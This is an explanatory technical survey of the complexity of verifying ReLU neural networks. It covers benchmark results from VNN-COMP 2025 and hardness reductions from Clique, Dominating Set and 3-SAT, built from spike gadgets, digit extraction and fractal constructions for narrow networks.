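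The experiments counted regions exactly, on lines and planes. In one, networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons learned random yes/no labels for points in the plane, a task that benefits from many regions. The predicted number before training was 96²/2 = 4,608, and the networks started close to it. For comparison, multiplying the layers' cell bounds gives 529³, or about 148 million, and 2^96 is about 8 × 10^28. Averaged over 40 training runs, the count grew by only a small constant factor during 2,000 passes through the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the counts also stayed near their starting values, even with some labels randomised.

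These results provide little information about small networks with many inputs. When k is at most d, the theorem gives only a bound of 2^k, so it offers no improvement for a network with 96 neurons and 784 inputs. The MNIST experiments counted patterns on lines and planes through the input space, but a verifier has to cover a region with up to 784 dimensions. The theorem is also compatible with worst-case hardness, because its bound is exponential in d and T may be large for an adversarially chosen network.

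### What practical verifiers solve

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the following more recent results for α,β-CROWN. An instance is one network with one requirement and a time limit, and solving it means finding either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network size | Instances solved |
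|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 neurons | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 128 neurons | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| SAT-ReLU (encoded 3-SAT formulas) | 2–100 | at most 700 neurons | 100 of 100 |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 1,750 neurons | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million parameters | 175 of 200 |
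| VGG-16 (large images) | 150,528 | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives 2^300 conceivable activation patterns, about 2 × 10^90. The bound from region enumeration is lower, but still about 1.8 × 10^38. Three tools nevertheless solved every instance within 116 seconds, and one of them, nnenum, solved some in less than two seconds. When researchers introduced this benchmark in 2017, some instances took days and others did not finish.

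Network size is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances change only a single pixel, and an input region that small probably leaves few neurons unstable. The competition report does not give the number of unstable neurons per instance, so readers cannot use it to confirm this explanation or to determine how far the tools stayed below 2^u branches.

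Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, gives more direct evidence that unstable neurons matter. It uses networks rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of these instances, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 10.9%. Some of the original networks came from ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN and nnenum had solved every instance and PyRAT had solved all but one. The comparison is only rough, because ReluSplitter also includes instances from other sources and has different time limits.

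Region enumeration can handle far more neurons when the network has few inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry used it in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) to prove that two-level lattice networks, which are built from a set of local linear functions, can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else is fixed. The competition includes lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all 32 instances.

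The solved rates also depend on how the benchmarks were chosen. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed images that a simple bound-propagation method could verify, so the rates would probably be higher on randomly chosen images. However, the time limits for a whole benchmark can total at most six hours, which tends to raise the rates by discouraging instances that need days.

The SAT-ReLU results are consistent with NP-hardness, since the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, a size that dedicated SAT solvers handle easily. The benchmark also shows that proofs can be much harder than counterexamples. PyRAT found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas, where one suitable input is enough, but completed the proof for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, where it had to rule out every pattern.

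Complexity theorems assume exact arithmetic, but verification tools use rounded numbers and sometimes give wrong answers. In 2025, every instance in the SoundnessBench benchmark had a hidden counterexample, yet NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. In response, Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition rules for 2026. A counterexample that violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 10^−4 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

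## Verifying shallow networks as the input dimension grows

The 3-SAT reduction shows that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and many inputs. With few inputs, region enumeration verifies such networks in w^d · poly(N) time. Froese and colleagues showed in 2026 that, under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can avoid having d in the exponent of its running time.

### One input per Boolean variable

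The standard hardness proof comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that also introduced the ACAS Xu networks as a verification benchmark. They turn a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable. For a clause whose literals have the values u₁, u₂ and u₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The output adds up the clause values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

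This works if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the numbers in between. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each variable x, where ε is a small constant, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that this test excludes none of them. With ε = 0.1, for example, the input x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. They replaced the expression with |x − 1/2|, which two ReLU neurons can compute and which equals 1/2 on the unit interval only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP, because Katz and colleagues had used a suitable input as the certificate without showing that such an input can have a short description.

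Sälzer and Lange then simplified the network to one hidden layer and one output. For n variables and c clauses it computes

Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the second sum contains the neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). On the unit box, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. The output can therefore equal n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. The network has n inputs and 2n + c hidden neurons.

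Sälzer and Lange proved that verification also stays NP-hard if each neuron has at most two nonzero incoming weights, or if all weights and biases come from a set of three values (one negative, zero and one positive). These networks have more than one hidden layer, however. The proofs so far use the unit box as the set of allowed inputs, with its corners representing the truth assignments. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that verification with one hidden layer is hard for every input set that contains a ball, so the corners are not essential.

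In all these proofs the input dimension grows with the instance. It must, because region enumeration verifies one-hidden-layer networks in polynomial time for any fixed input dimension d, so an NP-hardness proof with three inputs would imply P = NP. Packing several Boolean variables into one input does not remove this requirement, because an input that encodes 20 variables takes about a million values, and a single hidden layer needs separate neurons to distinguish them.

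A parameterized reduction therefore needs a source problem with few choices and many options for each. Clique has this form, since a solution consists of a few vertices from a possibly large graph. In *Open Problem*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) posed as an open question whether positivity is FPT in d for one hidden layer. A reduction from a coloured version of Clique later answered it.

### From coloured cliques to spikes

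In Multicolored Clique, every vertex of a graph has one of q colours, and the question is whether some clique contains exactly one vertex of each colour. This is at least as hard as Clique, because any Clique instance becomes a coloured one if we make q copies of each vertex, one per colour, and join two copies of different colours whenever the original vertices are adjacent. The problem is W[1]-hard in q, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) no algorithm solves it in time f(q) · |V|^o(q), where |V| is the number of vertices.

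Froese and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and one input per colour, so d = q. They give every vertex a number, and the value of input xᵢ represents the chosen vertex of colour i. The output is a sum of terms between 0 and 1, with one term for each colour and one for each pair of colours. A colour's term reaches 1 when that colour's input equals the number of a vertex of that colour, and a pair's term reaches 1 when the two inputs represent the endpoints of an edge.

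The building block is a spike, a function that is zero except close to one number a. Three neurons produce it:

max(0, 8(x − a) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − a)) + max(0, 8(x − a) − 1)

This function is 0 up to a − 1/8, rises to 1 at a, and falls back to 0 at a + 1/8. It then stays at 0 because the slopes 8, −16 and 8 cancel. Each vertex gets one spike in the input of its colour.

Edges are harder because an edge involves two inputs, and a neuron in the first hidden layer depends only on a weighted sum of them. The construction uses the plain sum. For an edge between vertices numbered a and b, it places a wider spike where xᵢ + xⱼ = a + b. This spike has slopes 4, −8 and 4 and reaches zero at a distance of 1/4.

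The vertex numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of positive integers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Numbering the vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 would fail because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, so an edge between vertices 1 and 4 could make vertices 2 and 3 look adjacent as well. A greedy algorithm builds a Sidon set by starting with 1 and repeatedly including the smallest new integer that does not repeat a sum, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The n-th number grows at most in proportion to n³, so the numbers stay short and a computer can find them in polynomial time.

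With three neurons per spike, the network has 3(|V| + |E|) hidden neurons, where |E| is the number of edges. There are q colour terms and C(q, 2) pair terms, so the output is at most q + C(q, 2). If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, using the numbers of its vertices as the input produces this maximum.

For the converse, suppose the output exceeds q + C(q, 2) − 1 at some input. Every term is at most 1, so none of them can be zero. A positive colour term means xᵢ is less than 1/8 from the number of exactly one vertex of colour i. For two colours i and j, the sum xᵢ + xⱼ is then less than 1/4 from the sum of the two vertex numbers. Different pairs of vertices have distinct integer sums, and the edge spikes extend only 1/4 in each direction, so the pair term can be positive only if the two vertices are adjacent. This holds for every pair of colours, so these vertices form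 a clique. If the graph has no such clique, the maximum is at most q + C(q, 2) − 1.

### A graph with six vertices

The example graph has three colours with two vertices each. The red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The graph has the following seven edges.

| Colours | Edges, with the sum of their numbers | Non-adjacent pairs, with their sums |
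|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 1–4 (5), 2–8 (10) | 2–4 (6), 1–8 (9) |
| Red and blue | 2–13 (15), 1–21 (22), 2–21 (23) | 1–13 (14) |
| Green and blue | 4–13 (17), 8–13 (21) | 4–21 (25), 8–21 (29) |

The network has three inputs and 3 · (6 + 7) = 39 hidden neurons. Its largest possible output is 3 + 3 = 6, which it reaches at the input (2, 8, 13) because these three vertices are pairwise adjacent. At (1, 4, 21) the output is only 5. All three inputs match vertices, and the sums 5 and 22 belong to edges, but no edge between green and blue has the sum 25.

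Inputs that differ slightly from a clique's vertex numbers still identify the clique. At (2.05, 8, 13), the red term falls to 0.6 and the two pair terms that involve red each fall to 0.8, so the output is 5.2. This is above 5, and the nearest vertex numbers are those of the clique. If we delete the edge 8–13 and its three neurons, the graph has no three-coloured clique and the output never exceeds 5.

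We turn this into a positivity question by setting the output bias to 1 − q − C(q, 2), which is −5 in the example. The maximum is now 1 if the graph has a clique with all colours and at most 0 if it does not. The input dimension d equals q, so this is a parameterized reduction, and positivity for networks with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in d. The construction takes polynomial time, so it gives another proof of NP-hardness.

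### Removing the biases

Froese and colleagues show that the problem is no easier without biases, even though the biases in this network determine where the spikes are. They use a technique they call homogenization. They also need networks without biases for their results on surjectivity and on zonotopes, a class of polytopes.

A first attempt is to add one input y and replace every bias b with b · y. For y = 1 this gives the original network. Without biases, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so for any positive y the new output at (x, y) is y times the old output at x/y and has the same sign. The attempt fails for negative y. In the example, the output bias becomes −5y. At x = 0 and y = −1 all spikes are zero, so the output is +5 whether or not the graph has a clique.

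Using −5|y| in the output layer solves this. It takes two more hidden neurons, since |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). The first hidden layer cannot use |y| because there is no earlier layer to compute it, so its biases remain multiples of y.

These multiples cause no problems because the spikes are symmetric. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the weighted sums of a spike's three neurons, including the terms with y. The formula for the spike gives z₁ − z₂ + z₃ = 0 for every input. Replacing (x, y) with (−x, −y) negates all three sums. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the spike's value changes by z₁ − z₂ + z₃, which is zero, so negative values of y give the same outputs as positive ones. For y = 0, each vertex spike becomes max(0, 8x) − max(0, 16x) + max(0, 8x), which is zero for every x. The edge spikes cancel in the same way.

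The new network has a positive output somewhere if and only if the old one does. It has q + 1 inputs and two more neurons than the old one, so the example now has four inputs and 41 neurons. In deeper networks, homogenization adds two neurons to every hidden layer so that |y| is available for all later biases.

### One more layer, one more level of a formula

A single hidden layer has to recognise the chosen vertices and check their edges at the same time, so the proof needs a Sidon set. With two hidden layers, the first can recognise the choices and the second can combine them. Froese and colleagues describe the proof for deeper networks as conceptually much simpler, although its conclusion is stronger.

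Dominating Set, the W[2] example from the first section, illustrates the idea. On a path of five vertices, numbered 1 to 5 in order, the question is whether two vertices dominate the rest. For each vertex, the chosen pair must include that vertex or one of its neighbours. These five conditions mean that the pair must contain at least one vertex from each of the sets {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5}.

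The network has two inputs, one for each chosen vertex. Its first hidden layer has a spike for every combination of an input and a vertex, which takes 3 · 2 · 5 = 30 neurons. For each condition, let T be the sum of all spikes that belong to its set. Two neurons in the second hidden layer compute

max(0, T) − max(0, T − 1),

which equals T up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. This value is positive exactly when at least one vertex of the set is chosen, so it acts as an OR. The output layer adds the five values and subtracts 4. At (2, 4) all five conditions hold and the output is 1. At (1, 3) the last condition fails and the output is 0. A positive output requires all five values to be positive, so the output layer acts as an AND.

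If both inputs choose the same vertex, the solution is smaller than the allowed size, and we can add any other vertex without violating a condition. The same argument works for every formula without negations.

Networks with more layers can evaluate deeper formulas. The problems used here are to decide whether a formula with t alternating levels of AND and OR has a satisfying assignment in which exactly q variables are true. Parameterized by q, they are W[t]-hard for even t if no variable is negated, and for odd t ≥ 3 if every variable is negated. The first hidden layer again translates the q inputs into chosen variables. Each further hidden layer evaluates one level of the formula, and the output layer evaluates the outermost AND.

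| Layers ℓ | Hidden layers | Problem that the network encodes | Hardness of positivity in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Multicolored Clique | W[1] |
| 3 | 2 | AND of ORs | W[2] |
| 4 | 3 | AND of ORs of ANDs | W[3] |
| 5 | 4 | AND of ORs of ANDs of ORs | W[4] |

At the odd levels, the variables are negated, so the innermost conditions require that certain variables not be chosen. An input halfway between two integers does not correspond to any variable, so it would satisfy all of these conditions. Froese and colleagues therefore add terms to the output that force every input to be close to an integer and any two inputs to be different.

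A second problem is that many small partial values could add up and make a false OR look true. Let M be the largest number of parts in any OR, and let ε = 1/(M + 1). The construction makes each AND function steep enough to be positive only if all its parts exceed 1 − ε. An OR can exceed 1 − ε only if at least one of its parts exceeds (1 − ε)/M = ε. An innermost condition that a chosen variable violates always stays below ε, so such conditions cannot make an OR count as true.

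Positivity with ℓ layers is therefore W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for every constant ℓ ≥ 2, and homogenization extends this to networks without biases. Hardness for a higher level of the W-hierarchy is more robust evidence of intractability. If someone found an FPT algorithm for Clique, W[1] would equal FPT, but positivity with two hidden layers could still be intractable.

### Related questions about the same networks

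The same constructions also show that approximating the maximum output over a polyhedron of inputs, within any multiplicative factor, is as hard as deciding positivity. With the output bias included, the maximum in the clique construction is either 1 or at most 0, and any such approximation would distinguish the two cases. For ℓ layers, approximating the maximum is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d.

Deciding whether a network is surjective, meaning that every real number occurs as an output, is also W[ℓ−1]-hard. A network without biases is surjective exactly when it has both a positive and a negative output. The homogenized example outputs −5 at x = 0 and y = 1, so it is surjective exactly when it also has a positive output.

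Other questions become hard with one more hidden layer. As in the hardness proofs for counting linear regions, an added ReLU neuron replaces negative outputs with zero. The result is the zero function if the original network is never positive, and otherwise a function with values between 0 and 1. Deciding whether an ℓ-layer network computes a nonzero function is therefore W[ℓ−2]-hard in d for ℓ ≥ 3. Deciding whether its function is convex is equally hard, because a convex function on the whole space that is bounded above must be constant. Both questions can be decided in polynomial time for networks with a single hidden layer.

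It is also W[1]-hard to decide whether a function computed by a network with two hidden layers can be computed with one. When the graph has a suitable clique, the function constructed in the proof is nonzero somewhere, but only inside a bounded box. A network with one hidden layer cannot compute such a function, because the slope of any function it computes changes along entire hyperplanes, which extend beyond any box.

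### What the lower bound says about brute force

The ETH also rules out exponents such as √d, as it does for Clique. The clique reduction produces a network with q + 1 inputs whose size is polynomial in |V|. An algorithm that decides positivity in time f(d) · N^o(d) would therefore solve Multicolored Clique in time f(q) · |V|^o(q), for a possibly different f, which contradicts the ETH. The bound holds for one hidden layer without biases, and also for any larger constant number of layers, since the extra layers can pass values on.

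The proof depends on the input dimension growing only linearly with q. A reduction that used about q² inputs would still show W[1]-hardness, but it would rule out only running times of the form N^o(√d).

For a constant number of layers, the exponent (ℓ−1)d of region enumeration is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, and Froese and colleagues call such methods "essentially optimal". The constant factor matters in practice. With six inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, w^d is 10^18. An exponent of d/2 would reduce this to 10^9, and the lower bound does not rule out a general algorithm with that exponent.

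The clique networks do not rule out such an improvement. A graph with 100 vertices in five colours, 20 per colour, and nearly all of the 4,000 possible edges gives a network of about 12,300 neurons. The bound on the number of cells in five dimensions is then about 2.3 × 10^18, but a program given the graph only has to try 20^5, or 3.2 million, combinations of vertices. In dense graphs the number of neurons grows like |V|², so w^d grows like |V|^(2q), which has twice the exponent of a direct search for the clique.

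### Sparse networks with small weights

Real networks often have many weights close to zero, and pruning removes some. The clique reduction shows that verification remains hard in general even for sparse networks with small weights. Before homogenization, each hidden neuron in the reduction has one or two incoming weights, none larger than 16, and every output weight is 1 or −1. Only the biases grow with the graph, and they stay polynomial in |V|. In the six-vertex example, the largest bias has absolute value 16 · 21 = 336. Homogenization turns the biases into weights on the input y, so each neuron then has at most three nonzero incoming weights.

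The networks are unusual in a different respect, because they have thousands of precisely placed spikes in only a few dimensions. Froese and colleagues suggest assuming a structure that keeps the number of linear regions small and the regions easy to list. They add that it is unclear which such assumptions would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. Hanin and Rolnick's average-case bound does not establish such a structure, because it is still exponential in d. The alternatives are to train networks in a way that guarantees efficient verification, or to use special architectures.

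### Open questions about the exponent and the hierarchy

No one knows whether an algorithm can achieve an exponent of αd for some constant α below 1. Such a saving is possible for Clique. Nešetřil and Poljak showed in 1985 how to find cliques of size p using fast matrix multiplication, and current multiplication algorithms give an exponent of about 0.79p instead of p when p is a multiple of three. No comparable method is known for positivity.

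The other main question is whether positivity with ℓ layers also belongs to W[ℓ−1] and is therefore complete for it. Completeness would make the number of layers correspond exactly to the levels of the W-hierarchy. If those levels differ, it would also imply that no FPT-time algorithm can convert every ℓ-layer network into an equivalent one with ℓ−1 layers.

So far only hardness has been proven, without a matching upper bound. For one hidden layer, the best known upper bound is still W[P], which follows from the short certificates described earlier. Positivity might also be W[2]-hard, which would be a stronger result than the reduction from Multicolored Clique gives. Froese and colleagues propose a hierarchy based on threshold gates as an intermediate step. A threshold gate outputs true when at least a given number of its inputs are true, so it resembles a neuron's weighted sum more closely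 than AND and OR gates do.

Later papers have not closed these gaps. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (August 2026) cites W[1]-hardness for one hidden layer but no matching membership result. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026) deals with deep networks with only a few neurons per layer.

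## Verifying deep networks with one input or few neurons per layer

For networks with one input, region enumeration takes w^(ℓ−1) · poly(N) time, which is polynomial for any fixed number of layers. Depth makes the problem hard because one real number can encode many discrete choices in its digits, and successive layers can extract these digits one at a time.

### Extracting digits with wide layers

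Froese and colleagues extract digits with step functions. For a threshold c, two neurons form the function

max(0, 2(x − c) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − c)),

which is 0 up to c − 1/2, rises to 1 at c and stays there. For an integer x, it equals 1 exactly when x is at least c.

Suppose the input is 472 and we want its decimal digits.

1. The first hidden layer contains steps at 100, 200, …, 900. Four of these nine steps equal 1, so their sum is the first digit, 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72.
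2. The second hidden layer applies steps at 10, 20, …, 90 to the remainder 72. Seven of them equal 1, which gives the digit 7 and leaves 2.
3. The third hidden layer applies steps at 1, 2, …, 9 to the remainder 2. Two of them equal 1, so the last digit is 2.

The sums and subtractions are affine, so they become part of the next layer's weights and need no extra neurons. Each layer has 18 neurons for its nine steps, plus one or two that carry the remainder and the earlier digits forward.

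In the hardness proof, the input has q digits in base n, and each digit is the index of one of n Boolean variables. The first q hidden layers extract these indices. The proof then adds the formula-evaluating layers from the previous section, which take the indices as inputs. For a formula with t alternating levels of AND and OR, the complete network has ℓ = q + t + 1 layers.

The earlier Dominating Set example, with two chosen vertices on a path of five, used two inputs and three layers. One input is enough if we number the vertices 0 to 4 and write the two chosen vertices as the digits of a base-5 number. The second and fourth vertices, which dominate the path, become x = 1 · 5 + 3 = 8. The network now has five layers and outputs 1 at x = 8.

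Non-integer inputs give meaningless digits. For 399.75, the step at 400 has the value 0.5, and the three "digits" are 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5. This does no harm, because the layers that evaluate the formula can produce a positive output on real inputs only if the formula has a solution of the required size.

The number of layers depends only on q and t, so the construction is a parameterized reduction for every t. Positivity with a single input is therefore NP-hard, and W[t]-hard in ℓ for every t. As shown earlier, it is also in W[P]. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm solves it in time f(ℓ) · N^{o(ℓ)}, so the exponent ℓ−1 of region enumeration is optimal up to a constant factor.

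For any constant number of layers, positivity is in XP when parameterized by the input dimension d. Without a limit on the number of layers, it is NP-hard even at d = 1, and therefore para-NP-hard in d. The same is true of deciding whether a network computes a nonzero function and of approximating its maximum within any multiplicative factor.

### Trading inputs for layers

The q digits can be split among d inputs, with at most ⌈q/d⌉ digits in each. The network extracts digits from all inputs in parallel, so it has ⌈q/d⌉ + t + 1 layers. For 100 choices and t = 2, this gives the following sizes.

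| Inputs d | Digits per input | Layers ℓ | ℓ + d | (ℓ−1)d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | 104 | 102 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 23 | 120 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 104 | 300 |

Under the ETH, no algorithm can run in time N^O(ℓ+d), which would be a large improvement over N^((ℓ−1)d) when ℓ and d are both moderately large. The lower bounds for constant ℓ and for constant d do not rule out such an algorithm, but the middle row indicates why it cannot exist. An exponent of 23 would be far too small for a problem with 100 independent choices, because the exponent must be proportional to the number of choices.

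Froese and colleagues set d to about √q, which makes ℓ about √q as well, so (ℓ + d)² is proportional to q. An algorithm for positivity with running time f(ℓ, d) · N^o((ℓ+d)²) would therefore contradict the ETH. This excludes an exponent of (ℓ + d)^1.9, for example. Since (ℓ−1)d is at most (ℓ + d)², region enumeration has the best possible exponent, up to a constant factor, among bounds that depend only on the sum ℓ + d.

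### Surjectivity with one and two inputs

Deciding surjectivity is easy for networks with one input, whatever their depth. With two inputs, it is NP-hard, and W[t]-hard for every t when parameterized by ℓ.

The proof starts from the one-input network for positivity and removes its biases by homogenization. As in the previous section, this adds an input y and replaces each bias with a multiple of y or |y|. The resulting two-input network has a negative output at x = 0 and y = 1, so surjectivity and positivity are equivalent for it, as in the clique construction.

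Homogenization requires one change to the digit extraction. At y = 0 all biases disappear, and the first layer's functions must then cancel. The spikes in the clique construction did so because their slopes add up to zero. The neuron max(0, x), which carries the input forward so that later layers can compute remainders, does not cancel. Froese and colleagues therefore bend its function back to zero beyond the range of valid inputs. In the decimal example, the replacement would be

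max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1000) + max(0, x − 2000),

which equals x between 0 and 1000 and returns to 0 at 2000. The step functions get a similar descent after 1000.

### Digits for narrow networks

Extracting a digit in base n with step functions takes about 2n neurons in one layer. The next question is whether verification becomes easier if every layer has only a few neurons. This is interesting only if the number of layers is unbounded, because a network with bounded width and depth has few neurons in total, which makes verification FPT.

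*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* studies the problem of deciding whether a network with one input between 0 and 1 outputs exactly 0 for some input. This is easy with one neuron per layer. Each layer then applies a monotone function, so the whole network is monotone. Its smallest and largest outputs therefore occur at inputs 0 and 1, and it outputs 0 for some input exactly when 0 lies between those two outputs.

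Wider networks can work with digits, but binary digits are unsuitable. A network that extracts the first binary digit of x would have to output 0 for every x below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 onwards, which a ReLU network cannot do because it computes a continuous function. The decimal example avoided this problem because its valid inputs were integers, which left room for a ramp between 399 and 400. The gap between neighbouring binary fractions halves with each additional digit.

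The solution is to write numbers in base 4 and use only the digits 1 and 3, a method that goes back to work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1991. Let 1 stand for true and 3 for false. The assignment 1, 0, 1 (true, false, true) then has the digits 1, 3, 1 and becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125.

A valid number lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if its first digit is 1, and between 3/4 and 1 if its first digit is 3. The gap between these two intervals has length 1/4, however many digits follow. A continuous function can use the gap to change from one value to the other:

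a(x) = 1 + 8 · max(0, x − 1/2) − 8 · max(0, x − 3/4).

This function gives the first digit of every valid number, and 4x − a(x) removes that digit. For 0.453125, the first digit is 1 and the rest is 0.8125, whose digits are 3 and 1. Using the digits 0 and 2, or 0 and 3, would also leave a gap, but using 1 and 3 keeps 0 free to mark a missing digit.

### Evaluating clauses with three neurons per layer

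The wide network with one input could store all extracted digits side by side. A network of width 3 cannot, so it must use each digit immediately and then put it back. It keeps two numbers throughout the computation: x, which holds the assignment, and p, which starts at 0 and records violated clauses. For a 3-SAT formula with n variables and c clauses, it processes the clauses one at a time as follows.

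1. Replace p with 3/4 + p/4. This marks the new clause as violated and moves the earlier record one digit to the right.
2. Extract the first digit a of x. If this value makes one of the clause's literals true and p is at least 3/4, subtract 3/4 from p.
3. Replace x with 4x − a + a/4^n, which moves the first digit to the end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all n digits have had their turn. The number x is then back at its original value, ready for the next clause.

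Suppose the formula consists of the clauses "not y₁ or y₂ or not y₃" and "y₁ or y₂ or y₃". The assignment 1, 0, 1 violates the first clause and satisfies the second.

| Operation | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.453125 | 0 |
| Begin first clause | 0.453125 | 0.75 |
| y₁ is true | 0.828125 | 0.75 |
| y₂ is false | 0.359375 | 0.75 |
| y₃ is true | 0.453125 | 0.75 |
| Begin second clause | 0.453125 | 0.9375 |
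| y₁ is true | 0.828125 | 0.1875 |
| y₂ is false | 0.359375 | 0.1875 |
| y₃ is true | 0.453125 | 0.1875 |

In the last row, y₃ also satisfies the second clause, but p is already below 3/4 and stays the same. The final value 0.1875 has the base-4 digits 0 and 3, one for each clause, with the most recent clause first. A 3 marks a violated clause. The assignment 1, 1, 1, encoded as 0.328125, satisfies both clauses and gives the output 0.

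Three neurons per layer are enough for these operations. While the network computes a function of x, one neuron copies x from layer to layer, another builds up the function one ReLU at a time, and the third stores p. To update p, the network combines p and the literal's truth value e into the number e/2 + p/16, then applies a function with five linear pieces. Two neurons compute this update while the third stores x.

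The output is 0 for some valid encoding if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Verification at width 3 is therefore NP-hard if we allow only valid encodings as inputs. It is also in NP, since the digits are a certificate.

Because p records more than a yes-or-no answer, the network can count the violated clauses with a few more layers, still of width 3. Counting the encoded inputs with output 0 is then #P-complete, because it amounts to counting satisfying assignments. Johan Håstad's theorem on approximating 3-SAT implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose minimum output is 0 from networks whose minimum is close to c/8, so even a rough estimate of the minimum is hard to compute.

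### A fourth neuron for inputs that encode nothing

Verification normally covers every input in an interval or a box. Almost none of these inputs are valid encodings, and the width-3 network can give wrong answers on the invalid ones. For example, the formula with one variable y and the two clauses "y" and "not y" is unsatisfiable, and its only valid encodings are 0.25 and 0.75. For x = 0.4375, the first digit is 1, so y counts as true, which satisfies the first clause. Step 3 then turns x into 4 · 0.4375 − 1 + 1/4 = 1, whose first digit counts as 3. Now y counts as false, which satisfies the second clause, and the output is 0.

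*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* detects such inputs with the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 for 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2,

F(x) = 4x − 3 for 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1,

F(x) = 1 for all other x between 0 and 1.

F removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and returns 1 otherwise. Since F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. Applying F three times to 0.453125 gives 0.8125, then 0.25, then 0, while F maps 0.625 directly to 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2^n valid encodings with n digits. Each further application replaces every zero with two new ones nearby, producing a fractal pattern similar to the Cantor set. The network uses the same small function at every level, so it needs only two neurons per layer.

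F still jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network uses a continuous version that descends from 1 to 0 on short ramps of length ε just before these points. The ramps create false zeros, which are inputs that pass the test but encode nothing. With ε = 0.01, for example, the input 0.2475 lies on the first ramp and goes to 0.25, which the next application sends to 0, so it passes the test for n = 2. With these ramps, every false zero lies within ε of a valid encoding with at most n digits. Other continuous versions of F could produce false zeros anywhere when applied repeatedly.

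A filter then repairs the inputs near such encodings. It copies only the first n digits of x into a new number, writing a 1 wherever a digit is missing. For n = 2, it turns 0.2475 into 0.3125, whose digits 1, 1 encode the assignment with both variables true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment also violates a clause.

The complete network adds the result of the repeated F, called the fractal error, to the number of violated clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 at the encoding of a satisfying assignment. If it is unsatisfiable, the output is at least 1/2 for every x between 0 and 1, for one of three reasons:

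- The fractal error alone is at least 1/2. This happens for 0.4375 in the one-variable example, where the error is about 0.75.
- The first n digits of x are all 1 or 3. The filter then returns a valid encoding, which violates at least one clause.
- x is within ε of a shorter encoding. The filter then returns a number close to a valid encoding, and the count of violated clauses is at least 15/16.

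The network has to remember the fractal error while it evaluates the clauses, and this takes the fourth neuron.

| Stage | What the neurons hold or compute | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal error | x, and two neurons for F | 3 |
| Filter | old x, new x, one auxiliary value, fractal error | 4 |
| Clauses | x, p, one auxiliary value, fractal error | 4 |

Verification over the whole interval from 0 to 1 is therefore NP-complete at width 4. The result also covers positivity, because 1/4 minus the output is positive somewhere on the interval if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Two more layers that compute 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) map every real input into the interval, so the restriction on x is unnecessary.

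### The precision these networks require

The clause layers greatly amplify small differences in x, so ε must be tiny. The proof sets it to 4^−(c² + c + 2cn + 2n + 2). For three variables and two clauses, this is 2^−52, the spacing of double-precision numbers just above 1. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, ε has about 481,000 binary places. The number of places is polynomial in the size of the formula, as NP-hardness requires, but ordinary neural networks don't have weights this precise.

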